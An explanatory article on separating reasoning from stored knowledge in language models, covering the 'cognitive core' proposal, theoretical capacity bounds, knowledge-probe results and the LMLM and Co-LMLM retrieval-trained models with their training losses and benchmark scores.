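# Small reasoning models that look facts up instead of storing them

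## What it means to separate reasoning from stored knowledge

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network that produces text. It can usually name the capital of Peru without looking it up in a database, because training on a very large body of text has stored the fact somewhere in its weights. These are the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. The same weights hold the model's grammar, its ability to follow instructions, and whatever skill it has at working through a problem. The usual way of building a model does not separate these skills from the stored facts.

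Some researchers and companies propose separating a model's reasoning from its stored knowledge. A fairly small model would keep the language and problem-solving abilities and look up particular facts in an external collection. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, calls such a model a "cognitive core"; "reasoning core" is a plainer name for it.

### How facts get into the weights

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training then shifts the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The quantity that training drives down, the loss, is the sum over the whole text of

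−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t. Suppose the text reads "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769" and the model has given the year a probability of 1 percent. With natural logarithms, and counting the year as one token, that adds 4.6 to the loss. At 90 percent it would add 0.1. Nobody labels the date as a fact. It is one more token that the model predicts badly until the weights hold something that ties it to the name.

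In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) invented a population of people, gave each a unique name and six attributes (birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and home city), and wrote their biographies from sentence templates. They trained a small model of 44 million weights on these biographies, then measured how well it predicted each person's attributes in wordings it had not seen for that person. This tested whether the model had learned the facts or only memorized strings of text. The model first learned general statistics, such as that a city follows "is a native of" and that some cities are likelier than others. Its performance then plateaued for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. It learned to tie particular attributes to particular names only after this plateau. At the same point, it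 began to make confident predictions about people who were not in its training data, a small-scale version of chatbot hallucination.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact appears in real training text strongly predicts whether a model will recall it. Learning a fact can take hundreds of repetitions. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) planted invented facts in the training text of models with 360 million weights and tested recall with multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose steeply up to about 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000. Training text repeats Napoleon's birthday that often, but not the birthday of a small-town mayor.

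### The context, and what a lookup does

The context is the text a model can read while it answers: the question, any document the user has pasted in, and the words the model has produced so far. Reading it does not change the model's weights. In the podcast interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel compared how much Llama 3, a model from Meta, stores for each token it trains on and each token in its context. The 70-billion-weight version trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.07 bits of weight per token. A token in the context takes up about 320 kilobytes of working state, roughly 35 million times as much. This comparison does not measure how well a model uses what it stores, but it helps explain why Karpathy describes the weights as a "hazy recollection" of the training text and the context as working memory.

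Experiments support this too. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 30 million to 3 billion weights and gave them passages from a searchable collection when the models answered questions. For the larger models, they compared a collection of unseen text with one drawn from the models' own training text. The familiar text gave 72 to 92 percent of the improvement that the unseen text gave, so most of the benefit came from having the text at hand rather than from the text being new.

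A lookup (or retrieval) brings text into the context from a store, a collection of documents or short entries that sits outside the weights and that people can search and edit. Either the model or the software around it forms a query, and the software inserts the closest matches into the context. The model then continues predicting tokens from a context that now includes the answer. The effect lasts only for that conversation, so the same question in a new one needs another lookup.

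### Where and when was Napoleon born?

A model with no outside help must answer from its weights. According to earlier work summarized by Zucchet and colleagues, an early layer combines the tokens of a name into a single representation, the middle layers use it to look up associated information as if from a table, and a late layer picks out the attribute the question asks for. The model correctly answers that Napoleon was born on 15 August 1769 in Ajaccio, Corsica, because the training text repeats these facts so often. For one of his minor officers, the same process may well produce a birth date from the right period, with no sign that it is a guess.

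The second method is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which software searches a library with the question and places the best passages in the context. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) compares its own system with a RAG system that supplied four 100-word passages from Wikipedia. One of them might contain the paper's example sentence, "Napoleon was born on August 15th, 1769 in Ajaccio, Corsica to Letizia Bonaparte". The model then has to read the answer instead of recalling it. It has to pick out the birth date from other dates in the passage, such as 1804 for the coronation and 1821 for the death, and follow the passage where it disagrees with the weights.

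In the system that Zhao and colleagues propose, the model looks up facts mid-sentence. It writes "Napoleon was born on" and then, before the date, a marker that opens a lookup, the entity "Napoleon", a separator, the relation "Birth Date", and a marker that requests the value. The software then halts the model, searches the store, and inserts "August 15, 1769" and a closing marker. The model resumes and copies the date into its sentence from a few tokens back. Looking up the birthplace takes a second query with a different relation. The software matches queries to stored entries approximately, by comparing their numerical representations, so a query can find an entry that words the relation differently. If no entry scores above a threshold, the software inserts the word "unknown".

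Even here, the model relied on its weights to treat Napoleon as a person, predict a date after "born on", and name the relation in a way that would find the entry. Only the value came from outside the model.

### Three degrees of separation

Researchers were connecting language models to searchable text well before anyone proposed removing stored facts from the weights. Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, trained a model and its search component together, arguing that facts in weights are hard to locate and that covering more of them takes ever-larger networks. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, presented RETRO, which drew on a database of 2 trillion tokens and predicted text about as well as GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, with one twenty-fifth of the weights. They observed that enlarging a model increases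 both computation and memorization, and they set out to separate the two.

RETRO's weights nonetheless kept their facts. With retrieval switched off, it predicted text only slightly worse than an ordinary model. RAG as most people use it also adds a library to an ordinary model, whose weights still hold everything they learned in training. This is the lowest degree of separation. *KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) points out its known weakness, that the model may ignore the retrieved evidence or blend it with what it memorized.

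A lookup-trained model goes further. Zhao and colleagues mark the facts in the training text and leave the looked-up values out of the loss, so that training does not directly push the weights to hold them. They call the result an LMLM, which first stood for "large memory language model" and later for "limited memory language model". An LMLM behaves very differently from RETRO when its store is disconnected. In *CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a successor with 360 million weights scored 31.4 on a test of trivia questions with its store and 6.0 without it. An ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text without lookups, scored 7.5.

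Crespin and colleagues' own system, KARLA, falls between these two degrees. They trained finished models to query a store, and this training also leaves the stored values out of the loss. But the original training had already stored facts in the weights, and KARLA is meant to fall back on them when the store has no answer. We can therefore learn little about what a model's weights contain from how it behaves while its store is connected.

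A third arrangement keeps the facts inside the model but in a separate, learned memory module. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), from Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one called Engram. Engram uses the last few tokens of the text to compute an address in a very large table, fetches the rows of numbers stored there and adds them to the network's running computation. A gate reduces the contribution when the rows do not fit the rest of the context. Cheng and colleagues also call this a lookup, although no text enters the context. They propose using the table for names and stock phrases, which stay the same wherever they occur but which an ordinary model has to piece together again in its early layers each time. Training sets the table's values along with the other weights. A row for "Napoleon Bonaparte" could thus supply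 a ready-made representation of the man, but nobody could read his birthday from it. Feldman and colleagues object to learned memories in general because people cannot directly inspect or edit them.

### What the proposal claims

The proposal is that a model could reach a given level of ability with far fewer weights if training used those weights for language, general knowledge and methods of reasoning, and the model looked up specific facts in a store when it needed them. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez, 2025) proposes a version limited to language, in which a "fundamental language model" keeps vocabulary, grammar and the ability to understand meaning, and relies on external tools for facts. The paper distinguishes this from RAG, which adds retrieval to a full-scale model, whereas a fundamental language model would be small because it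 has less to store.

Serious proponents still want the model to store some knowledge. Karpathy would keep a basic curriculum in the weights, since a model that looked up everything could not think. Zhao and colleagues use a sentence about Napoleon's birth to show which knowledge to keep. That Napoleon had a mother who gave birth to him at some place and time is common knowledge, and it belongs in the weights because the same is true of every other person. The date, the town and the mother's name are specific knowledge, useful in few other contexts, so they belong in the external store. On this view, the test is whether a piece of knowledge transfers to other contexts, which can't be judged by its frequency alone.

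Collado-Montañez and colleagues concede that a strict boundary between competence in language and knowledge of facts is difficult to define, because communication relies on shared knowledge of the world. Corsica is an island, and it had only just come under French rule when Napoleon was born. These look like specific facts, but a model without them would misunderstand many sentences about his youth.

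Proponents have not yet fully separated reasoning from stored knowledge. Zhao and colleagues report that some facts remain in the weights of their models, which are small by current standards and trained only on Wikipedia. *HRM-Text* (2026) presents a compact model that does well on mathematics after training on 40 billion tokens, a small amount for a language model, and argues from this that a reasoning core could be split from factual storage. Its developers have not yet attached a store of facts. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) uses Karpathy's term "cognitive core" more loosely, for a small model that learns when to put a question to larger models and how much computation to spend on the answer. The small model does hold fewer facts, but the facts it relies on are in the larger models' weights, where they are no easier to read or correct.

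### Where the views part

There are three competing views on separating reasoning from stored knowledge. The first is that a small reasoning model should look facts up in an external store. The second is that reasoning constantly draws on stored knowledge, so a model without stored facts would also reason worse. The third, held by advocates of a learned memory module, is that facts and computation should be separate but both inside the model.

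The disagreement is partly about whether a fact in the context is as useful to a model as the same fact in its weights. Consider the question "Who was king of France when Napoleon was born?" This is a two-hop question because answering it requires joining two facts, that Napoleon was born in 1769 and that Louis XV was king that year. A model that holds both facts in its weights may be able to join them without writing anything down. A reasoning core has to look up the year, recognize that it now needs a list of reigns, and look that up too. Experiments are needed to determine whether small models reliably do this and whether they use the retrieved facts properly.

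It is unclear how much knowledge can be put in a store. Zhao and colleagues include only facts that fit the pattern of entity, relation and value, such as a person's birth date, and they describe anything broader as an open problem. A physician's sense of which symptom to take seriously doesn't fit that pattern.

Where a model's facts are stored affects control as well as cost. If the only copy of a fact is a readable entry in a store, a person can inspect, correct or delete it, or restrict who may query it. An ordinary model with retrieval (RAG) doesn't give the same control, because it also holds facts in its weights. If someone deletes every passage about Napoleon from the store, the model can still answer questions about him.

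## The case for a small model that looks facts up

Proponents of a reasoning core mainly argue that it would cost less, because stored facts use up most of a large model's weights and a lookup could supply those facts instead. Some also believe that stored facts make a model think worse. Karpathy made both arguments in his October 2025 interview with Patel.

### Karpathy's cognitive core

Karpathy says that pretraining, the long first phase of training on internet text, does two unrelated things. It gives the model knowledge, and it develops small internal procedures, such as the ones that let the model continue a pattern that first appears in its context. Karpathy considers these procedures the intelligence, and would like to keep them and remove most of the knowledge.

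Models may rely too much on what they remember. Karpathy observes that agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, do badly when a task is unlike anything on the internet, and he suspects that they would do better with less memory. Patel points out that small children forget almost everything that happens to them yet learn languages very quickly. Karpathy agrees that poor memory is an advantage for people because it forces them to look for general patterns. A language model can reproduce a string of random characters after one or two training passes over it, and Karpathy thinks that all this remembered text distracts the model.

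Karpathy gave no experiment for this. *Does Your Model Generalize or Memorize*, a summary of a study of memorization, provides some supporting evidence: models memorize until they reach capacity and only then start to generalize. But large models passed that point long ago. Llama 3, with 0.07 bits of weight per training token, could never have memorized most of its training text. We can therefore learn little from this finding about whether a large model would reason better if someone removed the facts it has memorized.

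The argument about size is separate from the one about distraction. Karpathy put the best models at around a trillion weights and guessed that a very good core might need only a billion. He attributed the difference to the training text. A random document from a pretraining set is usually junk, such as stock tickers, and a model has to be very big to compress so much of it. "Most of that compression is memory work instead of cognitive work," he said. His remedy would be to have capable models filter the training text down to the parts that teach thinking, then train the small model on those parts, probably by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a much better model. Given a factual question, the resulting core would recognize that it lacked the answer and look it up.

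Patel thought a billion weights was too many. He argued that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with 20 billion weights, already did much better than the original GPT-4, which he put at more than a trillion, and that this trend might continue. Karpathy answered only that it should take "at least a billion knobs to do something interesting", and neither estimate comes from a calculation.

Karpathy also conceded that "practically speaking, you want the model to have some knowledge", and would remove only esoteric knowledge. The proposal depends heavily on how much basic knowledge remains, and its critics believe that good thinking needs a great deal.

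### A tiny model with a very long context

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described a similar ideal in May 2025, for a different reason. In a live interview transcribed in Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025), an audience member asked whether training models further for particular uses was just a stopgap. Altman replied that the "platonic ideal state" was "a very tiny reasoning model with a trillion tokens of context". Users would put every conversation, book and email of their lives into the context, along with data from other sources, and companies would do the same with their records. Nobody would retrain the model or adapt its weights to a customer.

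Karpathy wants to remove public facts from the weights. Altman was talking about private facts that change every day and appear in no public training text. An email can enter the context as soon as it arrives, but training it into the weights could take hundreds of repetitions.

Altman said this was not yet possible, and a rough calculation shows why. At 320 kilobytes per token, Patel's figure for Llama 3, a trillion tokens of context would take up 320 petabytes of memory. A tiny model would need far less per token, but even at a hundredth of that figure, one user's context would take up about 3 petabytes. Lookup approximates Altman's ideal with far less memory. The emails stay in a store on disk, and only the few that bear on a question enter the context.

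### What a fact costs in weights

Information theory gives a way to measure Karpathy's "memory work". If a fact could have any of n equally likely values, recording which one is true takes log₂ n bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of the year an institution was founded. There are about 500 years between 1500 and 2025, so recording the right one takes about 9 bits. A cleverer model can't reduce this number by much, because it can't work out the year from anything else it knows.

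Allen-Zhu and Li (a different Li) measured how many bits a weight can hold in *Physics of Language Models* (2025). Like Zucchet and colleagues, they trained models on biographies of invented people, but they used up to 20 million people and models of many sizes. From each model's accuracy they calculated the minimum number of bits it must have stored. With enough training, the models reached about 2 bits per weight, whatever their size or shape. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 did not reduce this capacity, but storing it in 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per weight. Li also cites Morris and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 bits per weight.

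At 2 to 4 bits per weight, a model with a billion weights could hold at most 2 to 4 billion bits, or 220 to 440 million facts of 9 bits each. Storing that many would leave no room for grammar or reasoning.

Real models store facts less efficiently than this. Allen-Zhu and Li reached 2 bits per weight only when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. When they mixed seven tokens of junk with every token of useful biography, the capacity for useful facts at 100 appearances fell by a factor of 20. This is a controlled version of Karpathy's complaint about internet text, but it also suggests a simpler remedy than removing facts from the model. When they put a special token in front of every useful passage, the models learned to favor those passages, and capacity fell only by a factor of 2.

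Allen-Zhu and Li also concluded that a model with 7 billion weights, which is small by today's standards, could store 14 billion bits. They believe this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. If they are right, storing an encyclopedia does not explain why the largest models need a trillion weights, which weakens the proponents' capacity argument. The argument is stronger for facts that are too obscure for an encyclopedia, and for facts that training text repeats too rarely for a model to store them efficiently.

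### Bigger models know more, and newer ones do not

Li tested whether real models follow this arithmetic. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, from questions that a model with half a billion weights answers correctly to questions that almost no model does. Many ask for the founding year of a museum, bridge or sports club. Others name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one paper, system, employer or co-author. Li left out questions that a model could answer by applying a rule. After an audit, Li scored the models on the 1,311 questions that had no ambiguous names or labels.

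Li gave the questions to 93 open models of published size, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights. Scores rose almost linearly with the logarithm of size, by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase. Size alone accounted for 91 percent of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91).

Part of that fit comes from how Li chose the questions. Li sorted them into tiers using six reference models of increasing capability, and dropped the roughly 15 percent that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong. This favors questions that larger models answer more accurately. But the R² was 0.90 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that Li did not write, although Li had scores for only ten models.

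The more important result for the proposal concerns time. Earlier researchers had found that the ability packed into each weight doubles about every three and a half months, so that a small model of 2026 matches a much larger one of 2023 on common tests. If facts followed the same trend, scores on Li's questions should have risen by about 1.3 points a month among models of equal size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, they rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li then compared several well-known tests with the new questions, using the developers' published scores:

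| Test | What it mostly measures | Models | R² with log size | Gain per month at equal size (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li's questions | obscure facts | 93 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA | facts | 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| MMLU | school and university subjects | 30 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | harder version of MMLU | 25 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science problems | 30 | 0.52 | 1.99 |

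The more a test depends on reasoning, the more newer models of the same size have improved on it.

An outside check makes Li's result about time more credible but Li's estimates of the sizes of closed models, such as GPT-5.5, less so. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that the code for Li's first version did not score models as the paper described and that about 9 percent of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Their corrections cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion weights to about 1.5 trillion. Li agreed that the method could not reliably size closed models, and wrote that AI agents had generated the paper, code and data in about four days, with no outside review. The revised version gives wide ranges for the sizes instead.

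Sturb and LawrenceC found no improvement over time in any of their tests. They allowed for differences between developers and between model families, removed the reference models, and scored the answers in two ways. Some newer models decline to answer when they are unsure, and the revised scoring counts this as ignorance, which could hide real gains in knowledge. But there was also no improvement under the first scoring, which penalized wrong answers more than refusals.

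If developers keep finding ways to fit more reasoning into each weight but no way to fit in more facts, facts will take up a growing share of any model that stores them. Thinking for longer does not make up for a missing fact. Li compared 30 models with and without extended reasoning, and it added 2.3 points on average and nothing on the most obscure questions. A lookup could often supply the missing fact. The models were especially bad at the founding years of towns, which a town's Wikipedia page typically gives once, in the history section. They also tended to guess, and 37 to 47 percent of their answers to these questions were wrong years. A core of the kind Karpathy describes would have looked the year up.

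The same findings also support the case for large models. If facts do not compress, a bigger model will know more than a smaller one however good training methods become, and anyone who wants answers without a lookup needs a model large enough to store the facts. Li concludes that scaling has not ended, and that the popular tests no longer measure the part of it that can't be compressed.

Li also did not show that a model can reason without stored facts. Li assumes that a model's weights divide into shares for facts, skills and language, but did not measure those shares. The models that improved on GPQA had all kept the facts they learned in training.

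### A proof that lookup scales

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) formalized the capacity argument as two theorems in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*. They treat a fact as a name, an attribute and a value, such as "Thierry de Sienne", "birthplace" and "Germany". They compare a model that answers "Where was Thierry de Sienne born?" from its weights with one that looks the answer up in a database, using the query "FIND birthplace FOR Thierry de Sienne".

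The theorem about memorizing gives a minimum size:

P ≥ (N / b) × Σₐ log₂ |Vₐ|

Here P is the number of weights, b the number of bits in each weight, N the number of names, and |Vₐ| the number of values that attribute a can take. P weights of b bits each can be set in at most 2^(bP) ways. Every possible database needs its own setting, because a model with fixed weights gives the same answers each time. So there must be at least as many settings as databases, and taking logarithms of both gives the formula.

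In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, each person had one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations, which comes to about 31 bits per person. Storing these facts for a million people would take at least 2 million 16-bit weights, and about 16 million at the 2 bits per weight that they measured. Doubling the number of people doubles the requirement.

According to the lookup theorem, a transformer (the standard type of language model) with at most eight layers can answer every such question if it has a correct database to query. The proof constructs such a network. An early layer identifies which attribute the question is about, and the network writes the matching start of the query. It then copies the name from the question one token at a time, and when the value comes back, it copies that into the answer. Copying a name takes no knowledge of the person, so the same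 network works for any number of people, and its size depends on the number of attributes instead.

Houliston and colleagues then trained very small models, with 2,000 to 600,000 weights, and looked for the smallest that recalled 95 percent of the facts. Models that memorized needed about 8 more weights for each additional fact. The facts average 7.8 bits, so these models stored just under 1 bit per weight. Models with a database also needed more weights as the number of facts increased, but only up to about 1,000 facts.

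The reason for this change bears on Karpathy's claim that poor memory forces a learner to find general patterns. When there were few facts to learn, the models with database access memorized the answers instead of looking them up. When the researchers connected them to a new database, they did worse than a program that always gives the same answer. With more facts to learn, they learned to write proper queries that also worked on databases they had never seen. The models are thousands of times smaller than the core Karpathy has in mind, and the skill they learned was copying, but running out of room to memorize did push them to learn a general method.

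The researchers also tested already trained models with 135 million to 8 billion weights. Teaching these models to use a database worked better than training new facts into their weights, and it damaged their existing abilities less.

Both theorems rest on assumptions that favor lookup. The memorization theorem covers the worst case, in which any combination of values is possible and the model must get every one right. Real facts are often related. For example, a person's birthplace helps predict their language. Odonnat (2026), in a talk also titled *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, showed that the required model size falls as the facts become more correlated. It still grows in proportion to the number of independent facts, but that number can be much smaller than the total.

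The theorem about lookup assumes that the database always returns the right value for a correctly written query, and that questions, queries and answers all follow fixed templates. It proves that a suitable network exists, but not that training would find it. The upper limit on the network's size rises with the square of the number of attributes, so it is ten thousand times higher for a thousand attributes than for ten. The facts still take up space in a store that grows with each new fact, although a gigabyte on disk costs much less than a gigabyte of weights in a processor's fast memory.

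Each question in this setting names one person and asks for one attribute, so the model never has to work out what it needs to look up. The theorem does not cover two-hop questions, such as the one about the king of France at Napoleon's birth.

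## How a model is trained to look facts up instead of memorizing them

Houliston and colleagues proved that a small network can look up any number of facts, but they left open whether training on ordinary text would produce such a network. A group at Cornell University has made the fullest attempt so far to train one. It built its first models, the LMLMs, in 2025, and *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2026) gives the final account of them. A second set, Co-LMLM, followed in a July 2026 paper by Feldman and colleagues. The "Co" stands for "continuous-query", a new way to look facts up in the store.

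Both sets of models start from random weights, because teaching a trained model to use a store does not remove the facts it has already memorized.

### Marking the facts

Ordinary text does not show which of its words are facts worth looking up, so someone has to mark them across billions of tokens before training starts. A leading commercial model could do this well, but running one over a whole training corpus would cost far too much, according to the release page for *CoLMLM Fact Span Annotator*, one of the tools the group publishes under the name lil-lab. In both projects, a large model therefore marked a small sample, and much smaller models learned from that sample how to mark the rest.

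In the 2025 project, OpenAI's GPT-4o inserted lookups, each made up of an entity, a relation and a value, into sample passages. Because GPT-4o reads a whole passage before annotating it, it sometimes inserted a lookup that could not have been predicted from the preceding words. A language model writes from left to right, so it could not learn to produce such a lookup. Zhao and colleagues therefore briefly trained a model with 8 billion weights on the annotations and discarded the 10% of lookups it predicted worst. They then trained a second copy of the same model on about 2,000 cleaned passages and used it to annotate the training corpus, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

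For the 2026 project, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro marked 60,000 documents, a quarter of them from Wikipedia and the rest from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. It processed each document in pieces of 512 tokens, because its annotations got much worse on long texts. Its instructions were to mark what a person might plausibly type into a search engine. One example in the instructions is the opening of an article on the Polish painter Stefan Gierowski, with his birth date, date of death, nationality, profession and place in the post-war avant-garde marked. Each marked span comes with a question, such as "When was Stefan Gierowski born?", and a paraphrase of the answer, such as "May 21, 1925" for the article's "21 May 1925". The question may not use anything that appears later in the document, for the same reason that Zhao and colleagues filtered their lookups.

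Two small models then took over the annotation. The first labels every token as the start of a fact, the continuation of one, or neither. The second, with 1.5 billion weights, writes the question and the paraphrase. Feldman and colleagues checked the pair on passages from 25 Wikipedia articles, using Claude Opus 5 as the judge and reading several of the articles themselves. The first model missed only 19 of 723 facts. But it marked too many spans, 790 compared with Gemini's 620, and only 76 percent of the annotations were correct in every part.

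These errors affect what the model memorizes. If the annotators miss a fact, the model learns it in the usual way. If a question reveals its own answer or a detail from later in the document, some of that knowledge can also end up in the weights. The researchers counted such leaks in about 2 percent of all annotations.

### Why the model is not taught what it looks up

An ordinary model's loss adds up −log p for every token in the text. Zhao and colleagues multiply each term by a switch, mₜ:

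L = −Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where mₜ is 0 if the token belongs to a looked-up value or is the marker that closes the lookup, and 1 otherwise. If M is the set of positions with mₜ = 0, the masked set, then the loss is simply the usual sum over all positions outside M.

The annotated sentence about Napoleon contains his birth date twice, once inside the lookup and once in the sentence itself. Only the first is in M, so the second still counts toward the loss. But this puts little pressure on the weights to store the date, because the model can copy it from the lookup a few tokens back. If copying gives the year a probability of 95 percent, the year adds only 0.05 to the loss, and learning to link it to Napoleon's name could barely lower the loss further.

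The remaining loss comes mostly from writing the lookup. The model has to start a lookup for a birth date after "Napoleon was born on". The same pattern works for every other person in the corpus, so the training examples reinforce one another. Zhao and colleagues conclude that learning to look facts up is easier than memorizing them.

The group tested the mask on its own with TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, so no model could have learned the facts beforehand. One model trained on the annotated text with the ordinary loss. Its loss on the looked-up values fell quickly, which means it was memorizing them. A second model's loss on those values stayed high throughout training with the masked loss, and it did about as well as the first on the rest of the text. This was a short run on a small, clean set in which GPT-4o had annotated every answer. When the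 group disconnected the store after the Wikipedia training, they found that some facts had still reached the weights.

Zhao and colleagues also asked whether a model should look up every fact the annotators mark. Remembering a common fact might be more efficient, and removing it might damage the model's general ability. They trained one model with lookups and one without, each for a single pass over the data, and compared their losses on the few tokens after each lookup. A large gap meant that the ordinary model had trouble learning the fact. They then trained a series of models that looked up the hardest 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the facts, or all of them. Prediction and factual accuracy improved with each increase, and scores on tests of language understanding did not fall. They therefore found no sign that looking up fewer facts would be better, at least for facts that fit the pattern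 of entity, relation and value.

### From a written query to a hidden state

The 2025 models write their queries as text, for example "Napoleon" and "Birth Date". Anyone can read such a query, but the model must generate several extra tokens for every fact, and the fact has to fit the pattern of a name, a short relation and a value. Gemini's instructions for the later project include a sentence about the writer Darcy Frey, who in 1991 began a nine-month stay with a high-school basketball team. The sentence answers the question "What did Darcy Frey start doing in 1991?", but it has no natural short relation and value. The query also contains only a few words, while the right answer may depend on the whole passage.

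When a fact should come next, Co-LMLM produces a single opening marker. The software takes the model's hidden state at that marker and uses it directly as the address to search for, so the model writes no query. The hidden state is the list of numbers that the network has computed from everything written so far, and from which it would normally predict the next token. In the model with 360 million weights, the list has 960 numbers.

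Such an address is useless unless the right entry lies close to it, so training needs a second term in the loss:

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) + λ · C, with the sum over all t outside M.

C is a contrastive term, which rewards the model for placing matching things close together and other things far apart. In its standard form it is

C = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(s(qᵢ, kᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(qᵢ, kⱼ)/τ) ].

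Here N is the number of facts, qᵢ is the hidden state at the marker for fact i, kᵢ is a vector computed from the annotator's question about that fact, and s measures how similar two vectors are, with a maximum of 1. The sum in the denominator includes the vectors kⱼ for questions about other facts, so the fraction is the probability of picking the right question out of the whole group. C is the same kind of loss as the next-token loss.

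Feldman and colleagues set λ, the weight of this term, to 0.25, and τ to 0.07. The small τ magnifies differences in similarity. If the right question has a similarity of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.6, the right one counts exp(0.3/0.07), or about 73, times as much.

Training teaches the model to open a lookup after "Stefan Gierowski (" and to have a hidden state there that resembles the question "When was Stefan Gierowski born?" It does not teach the model the date. The paraphrase, "May 21, 1925", goes between the markers and is excluded from the loss. The model learns to turn it into the article's wording, "21 May 1925", and so learns to restate what the store returns instead of only copying it.

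### How the store is built and searched

The entries in the store come from the same annotations used to prepare the training text. In the 2025 project, these annotations yielded 54.6 million entries about 9.5 million entities. A separate small language model turns each entry into a vector, and the software compares these vectors with the vector of a written query. In Co-LMLM, each entry pairs a key, which is the vector for its question, with the fact itself in ordinary text. The software groups the keys into 65,536 clusters so that it can search only the clusters near the query.

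In one published example, Co-LMLM was asked who wrote the novel *Smoke*. It opened a lookup before writing any of its answer. The software paused generation, searched with the model's hidden state, and inserted "Lisa Unger" and a closing marker. The model wrote the name and continued the sentence, then opened another lookup. It received "author of contemporary fiction" and wrote "contemporary fiction author". Before scoring an answer, the researchers removed the inserted text, so the model got credit only for what it wrote itself.

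If no key has a similarity of at least 0.7, the software inserts nothing and the model continues from its weights. The 2025 models instead received the word "unknown" in this situation when they wrote biographies. Falling back on the weights lets Co-LMLM answer questions that the store does not cover, but the model can still produce a date when a search finds nothing.

To test whether the hidden state makes a better query than a written question, Feldman and colleagues trained another version on the same annotated text but had it write a full question before each fact. At 360 million weights, this version scored 7.5 on the factual test SimpleQA, against 21.7 for Co-LMLM. It also took about 29 milliseconds to form each query, not counting the search, against 2.2 for Co-LMLM. Nearly all of the extra time went into writing the question, which was about 13 tokens long.

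This exchange makes the model harder to inspect. A person can still read the text that comes back from the store, but cannot tell from the 960 numbers what the model was looking for.

### Predicting text

The group compared each model with one of the same size trained on the same text without lookups. Their first measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

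The four sizes of LMLM, from 124 million to 382 million weights, had perplexities about 2 points lower than their twins on average. Co-LMLM's gains were larger. On text from Simple English Wikipedia, the 135-million-weight model had a perplexity of 11.8, against 14.4 for its twin. The 360-million-weight model had a perplexity of 10.5, against 14.0 for its twin. The larger twin's perplexity was only 0.4 lower than the smaller twin's, though it had more than twice as many weights.

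The two kinds of model are hard to compare because lookups add tokens that the original text does not have. Zhao and colleagues report one perplexity that assumes perfect lookups and another in which the model's queries actually go to the store. Even the second slightly favors the lookup model, because the researchers, not the model, decide where each lookup happens. Feldman and colleagues therefore calculated a pessimistic version that also penalizes the model for failing to predict the opening marker. The ranking of the models did not change.

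### Factual scores and language understanding

Feldman and colleagues then tested the models on factual questions. The subset of PopQA they used covers entities whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 100 views a month. SimpleQA, which they used in a corrected edition, has 1,000 difficult questions, each with a single short answer. TriviaQA has broader and often easier questions. For FactScore, the model writes a biography of a named person, and a checker splits the text into separate claims and counts how many it can verify. The last column of the table is the average score on five multiple-choice tests of everyday reasoning and elementary science, where random guessing would average 30.7.

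| Model | Training text | PopQA | SimpleQA | TriviaQA | Biographies | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary twin, 135M weights | Wikipedia | 15.2 | 0.1 | 6.4 | 10.4 | 38.4 |
| Co-LMLM, 135M | Wikipedia | 47.3 | 18.2 | 28.4 | 35.0 | 38.5 |
| Ordinary twin, 360M | Wikipedia | 16.2 | 0.3 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 41.8 |
| Co-LMLM, 360M | Wikipedia | 46.5 | 21.2 | 31.4 | 34.2 | 40.6 |
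| Ordinary twin, 360M | web pages and Wikipedia | 18.9 | 1.3 | 18.6 | 11.9 | 55.0 |
| Co-LMLM, 360M | web pages and Wikipedia | 50.6 | 21.7 | 36.9 | 33.3 | 55.1 |

The last two models trained on about 90 billion tokens, most of them from FineWeb-Edu. All the Co-LMLM models in the table used a store made from Wikipedia alone.

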